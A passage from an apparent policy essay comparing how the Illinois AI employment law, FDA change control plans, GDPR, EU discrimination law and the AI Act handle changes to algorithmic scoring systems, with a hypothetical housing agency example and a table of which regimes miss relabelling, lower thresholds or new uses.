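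Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for those groups, and must tell people when they use AI for such decisions. Because the law covers effects, an employer can breach it by lowering a cut-off or using a new label, as well as by adopting a new model. However, the law does not require employers to test for these effects after each change, and it does not cover benefits or policing. By contrast, a federal executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended discriminatory effects.

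### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer of medical software can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test and release them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as they stay within the device's intended use.

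The AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but most providers assess their own plans under the Act, whereas the FDA reviews plans itself.

A benefits agency could use such a plan too. The housing agency might ask an outside body to approve yearly retraining on random inspections, as long as the new model doesn't wrongly flag a larger share of households in any group. The plan would not let the agency change the target, the rules for recording it, the threshold or the action.

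The agency would have to choose a limit that it could measure. Suppose the old model wrongly flags 7 per cent of the households in a group that have no large overpayment. By the formula for detecting a change in an error rate, the agency would need about 10,900 such households in each of two samples to detect a rise to 8 per cent, and about 540 in each to detect a rise to 12 per cent. It would therefore struggle to check a promise to prevent any one-point rise in a small group.

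### Which changes each regime misses

| Regime | Rewritten label | Lower threshold | New or harsher use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR purpose limitation | Covered only if the stated purpose is narrow | Missed | Covered if incompatible with the original purpose |
| GDPR rule on automated decisions | Missed | Missed | Covered if the decision comes to rest strongly on the score |
| EU discrimination law | Covered if it disadvantages a protected group | Same | Same |
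| AI Act's rule on modifications | Unclear, and missed if planned | Unclear, and missed if planned | Usually covered, unless planned |
| US federal memorandum | Depends on the agency's monitoring | Same | Probably covered |
| Illinois law | Covered if it has a discriminatory effect in employment | Same | Same |
| FDA change plans | Covered if the device changes in a way the plan doesn't allow | Same | Covered |

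All of these regimes have more trouble with drift that nobody causes. When inflation pushes errors that are smaller in real terms above a fixed limit of 600 euros, no one has edited a label, moved a threshold or found a new use for the system. A risk review might reveal the change, but only if somebody looks for it.

### Do stricter rules slow useful corrections?

Requiring approval for every change would delay good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the housing agency's inspectors make 2,000 visits a year and find no large overpayment on 60 per cent of them. The agency then finds a correction that would cut that share to 50 per cent. If approval takes six months, inspectors will make 100 more needless visits in the meantime.

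Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave the EU more time. The exemption for older systems gives this argument some support. A lender that discovers a bias in its old model could lose the exemption by redesigning the model, so it can avoid the cost of compliance by leaving the model unchanged.

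But a new assessment need not cause a long delay. CERRE notes that, under EU guidance on product rules, it does not have to repeat tests on aspects a change did not affect. A well-meant correction can also do harm, as when Amsterdam's reweighted model showed new biases in its pilot.

A better rule might treat changes differently according to whom they could hurt. An agency could raise the threshold for an investigation or stop freezing payments as soon as it saw a problem, and have the change assessed afterwards. It would need approval before adding people to the list or treating them more harshly. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't distinguish between these kinds of change. For scores used to offer help, such as extra medical care, the rule would have to be reversed, because a higher threshold would deny some people that help. Retraining is harder to classify,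 since a new model nearly always removes some people from the list and adds others.
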